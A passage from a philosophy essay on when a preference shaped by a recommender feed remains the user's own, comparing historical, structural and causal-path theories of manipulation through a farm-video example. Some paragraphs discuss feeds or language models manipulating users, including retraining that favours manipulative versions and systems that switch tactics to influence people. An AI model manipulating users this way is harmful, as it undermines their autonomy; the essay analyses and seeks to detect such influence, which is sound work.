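Path criteria are historical in form. Suppose two users both now have a preference of 6 and get service of 2. The feed conditioned the first user's preference. The second user's preference would have reached 6 whatever the feed did, because a friend moved to the country. With every preference path cut, the feed scores 4 for the first user and 8 for the second, whose baseline preference is 6. A criterion based only on the users' present minds could not distinguish them.

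However, a historical theory concerns how an existing attitude was formed, while a path-specific objective is used to evaluate an action by its future effects. The difference matters when a feed makes many decisions, because a fixed-state baseline is reset at each one. Judging whether a user's wish is their own would require a record of the wish's whole history.

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* combines historical and structural conditions. Its influence budget is historical in form, while its conditions on inner coherence and final endorsement come close to a structural theory. But the budget doesn't depend on the path by which preferences change, so a system could stay within it while conditioning people slightly, or exceed it by giving them excellent reasons.

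### What does cutting every path achieve?

A system with a path-specific objective doesn't aim to change people, but it may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues use judges as an example when discussing why designers might leave part of the world out of a reward. We may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. A judge who ignores those consequences may still cause them, for example by bringing down a government.

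In the example, the feed with every preference path cut chooses exposure. The user's preference then doubles from 2 to 4 without any reflection, and this change does not affect the score. The criterion constrains what the feed aims at, but not what happens to the user. It is therefore closest to causal sourcehood, which also concerns how an outside agent pursues an outcome. If the user lost interest in farms and took up sailing, a feed that gained nothing from P would have no incentive to bring them back.

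The fit is loose, though, because stability depends on what would happen in different circumstances, and a stable cause need not have an aim. If nearly everybody who sees the clips grows fond of farms, the decision to show them predicts the fondness very well. On Deery and Nahmias's definition, that decision might be the causal source of the fondness, much as a pothole might be the source of a crash.

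Firm steering can also come from outside the system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that even if a company trains its recommenders only on short-term results, repeated retraining and tuning may favour versions that manipulate people over a longer period, because those versions make more money. Suppose a company cuts every preference path in each version of its feed, but always keeps the version whose users buy the most farm equipment. No version has an incentive to change its users' preferences, yet the company may steer them as firmly as the land seller steered Karl. To prevent this, the designers would also have to apply the criterion to how the company selects versions.

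The resemblance to sourcehood also raises the question of whether we should want sourcehood. De Marco and Cyr describe Mac, who has a machine that can replace people's values by radio. A coffee cup falls on the button while he is driving, and the signal happens to hit Claudia, a kind woman asleep on a passing bus. She gets home, thinks over her new values and kills her neighbour. In a second version, everything happens in the same way, except that Mac was already driving to Claudia's house to use the machine on her, and would have done so if the cup had missed the button.

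On Deery and Nahmias's account, Claudia's own decision is probably the causal source of the killing in the first version, because the accident could easily not have happened. In the second version, Mac's plan is the source. De Marco and Cyr find it strange that the verdict on Claudia should change when the same signal did the same thing to her. They also describe a novice surgeon who, by pure luck, turns a kind person, Nelida, into a killer. His later patients die or become obsessed with petting penguins. Because his decision is such an unreliable way to produce a killer, Deery and Nahmias's account implies that Nelida is the source of what she does. A bypassing theory excuses Nelida, and it excuses Claudia in both versions.

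These cases concern responsibility for murder after a complete change of values, so we can't assume the same verdicts apply to somebody who has come to like farm videos. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, few people have explored how ordinary manipulation relates to the global manipulation discussed in the free will literature. But the same problem arose for the two Karls who saw identical videos, one of them on the land seller's feed. Sourcehood may distinguish them, while a bypassing theory treats them alike.

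The bypassing theory seems right about whether Karl's wish is his own. The difference in aims matters when deciding which feed to allow, because a feed that gains from changing people will search for ways to change the next million users, and one that gains nothing from it won't. Cutting every preference path is a sensible way to decide which feed to allow, but it doesn't settle whether Karl's wish is his own.

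### Who labels the paths?

The version that cuts only bypassing paths matches the bypassing theory because its designers specified which paths bypass reflection. If they instead cut the path through reflection and left the others, the four actions would score 5, 4, 8 and 7.5. The calculation would be just as correct, but the feed would condition people instead of reasoning with them.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) makes this dependence explicit in another field, the use of language models to simulate users. Researchers who give a model a persona want the persona to change only the answers that its named trait should affect. The paper calls paths through that trait admissible and all others forbidden. These labels come from a specification of what the trait covers, not from the causal structure itself.

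Such a specification is harder to write for human reflection. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people often accept testimony at face value if they think the source is credible. They also make quick choices by picking whatever they recognise, which can be rational if recognition is a good guide. Neither involves conscious deliberation, and neither is usually a sign of manipulation. If R stands for conscious deliberation, Ines bypasses her own judgement whenever she takes her cousin's word for something, but she doesn't bypass it if R includes any process sensitive to how reliable a source is.

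Appeals to emotion are more controversial. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) mentions an argument that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking bypass rational decision-making, but calls it doubtful that they are manipulative. It also says that its own broad definition of manipulation would cover moving stories, and jokes that work by making people briefly believe something false. Suppose the feed could also show a truthful and very moving film about a farming family, with P = 5 and S = 2.5. The film scores 7.5 if the designers decide that it helps people appreciate a reason, but only 4.5 if they decide that it bypasses reflection. Showing mixed videos scores 5, so the designers' decision determines which of the two the feed ranks higher.

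Labelling R correctly would not be enough, because an influence can go through reflection and still corrupt it. A drug that stops Karl from concentrating changes his preference by changing how he reflects. The designers would therefore have to distinguish influences that give someone something to reflect on from those that change how they reflect. The neighbour's forged accounts raise a different problem, since they leave Karl's reasoning intact. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people may engage their rational faculties and still deliberate on merely apparent reasons.

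We could detect some of these cases by adding a variable for the facts (F), with an arrow to M, and asking whether the material would have been different if the facts had been. If small farms had made more money, Ines's cousin might have stayed on his and told her so. The forged accounts would have shown the same profit even if every small farm in the country had gone bankrupt, and Karl's feed would probably have shown him the same clips. This test concerns what causes the material, so labelling the paths from M to P can't replace it. It also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so a careless adviser who never checks the figures fails it just as a liar does.

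The right label can also differ between people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. If a user asked the feed to use music to make them fonder of farm work, the conditioning would follow the same arrow, but under Mele's account it would no longer count against the preference. A designer who wanted to respect this would have to make the label depend on the user's earlier choice.

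Once designers have settled all of this, they have written a theory of bypassing in the form of a graph. They could also use the graph to express Christman's theory, by cutting the paths the user would object to on learning about them. For a user who wouldn't mind the conditioning, conditioning would again score 8, the same as giving reasons. So the formal method doesn't determine which historical theory to use, but it does make each theory's consequences easier to find. For example, it isn't obvious in advance that a feed with no reward for changing people will select the action that makes them fond of farms by mere exposure.

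### Should we look at present capacities instead?

A structural theorist may think that this attention to causal paths is misplaced. We can't change the conditioned user's past, but we can find out whether they are able to reconsider now, and protect that ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes autonomy as a bare capacity to make decisions from autonomy as an ideal, on which people decide autonomously only if they reach the decision in a way that meets certain criteria. The structural theorist can argue that companies and governments should protect the capacity. If they enforced the ideal, an official might overrule a competent adult because of videos the adult watched years ago.

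This reply is stronger than it seems in the four-action example, where reasoning and conditioning are assumed to leave people with identical minds. Real conditioning would often leave a trace. Suppose we show both users good evidence that small farms usually fail, and P falls from 6 to 3 in the user who had reasons but stays at 6 in the user whom the feed conditioned. How people would respond to new information is part of their present psychology, so a structural theory that requires sensible responses can treat these users differently without reference to their pasts. We need a historical theory only where the past has left no such trace, which may be rare outside thought experiments.

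But designers must choose how to influence people before the resulting attitudes exist. If giving reasons and conditioning would leave users equally able to reconsider, a structural theory of autonomy gives designers no reason to prefer one to the other. A structural theorist could still object that conditioning disrespects people or too often damages their capacities. These are good objections, but neither implies that a successfully conditioned preference is less the user's own.

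Present capacities are probably not easier to observe, either. In Kanwal and Tran's model, a person's preferences and beliefs are hidden variables that a system has to infer from what the person does and says. The choice-blindness experiments showed how misleading that evidence can be. A company can keep a complete record of the videos it showed Karl, so his past exposure may be better documented than his present state of mind.

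### What would we need to find out?

We can learn about M from a record of exposure, but a bypassing theorist also needs to know what happened between M and P. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures both ends of this path: the share of a model's replies that contain a particular manipulative cue, and whether people change their beliefs, say they would sign a petition, or donate a little money. The researchers chose the cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, so here too the labels come from people and not from the data. A reply may also contain both a manipulative cue that has no effect and a good argument that does.

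Even if we know the full causal model, we may not be able to work out how much of a change bypassed reflection. Suppose that familiarity makes people give more weight to arguments, so that P = M + R + 2MR, and that M and R both go from 0 to 1. P rises from 0 to 4, and the direct influence accounts for 1 of that if we switch it on before reflection, but 3 if we switch it on after. This doesn't matter for a theory on which autonomy depends only on whether any influence bypassed reflection, but a theory that treats autonomy as a matter of degree needs a way to decide which calculation is right.

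*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* notes that if no admissible path leads from an intervention to an outcome, the total effect is the forbidden effect, so there is no need to separate the paths. For example, a company could show two random groups of users the same farm clips, but repeat them every evening for one group. If the repetitions gave people nothing new to think about, any extra fondness in that group bypassed their reflection. This experiment can measure the average effect of the repetitions, but the company has to assume that they didn't prompt people to think more.

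Christman's test depends on a reaction that usually never occurs, but a company could produce it in a sample of users. It could tell a thousand users what the feed had shown them, what it had left out and why, and ask a few weeks later whether they still felt their new interests were their own. Their answers would be some evidence of how similar users would react if they were told. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that just asking people whether a system has changed them may lead them to say yes. The company would also have to decide how much detail makes the explanation adequate, and it has an interest in keeping the explanation short.

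Judging sourcehood requires knowing a great deal about the system, but not whether Karl reflected. Knowing the system's reward is not enough, since a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human writing that contains it. A better test is to change how simulated users respond and see whether the system switches tactics to get the same result. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that such adaptation would be a sign that the system was planning to influence people. Outside researchers seldom have the access this test requires. In 2023, for example, Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm, but not the weights of the models inside it.

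A path-specific objective requires the system's reward, a causal graph and an estimate of the preferences each person would otherwise have had. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe even in part. Only the company is likely to have the data for such estimates. A regulator with only a record of what people saw could look for one-sided material or repeated appeals to guilt, but could not tell whether the feed would have shown something else if these had failed.
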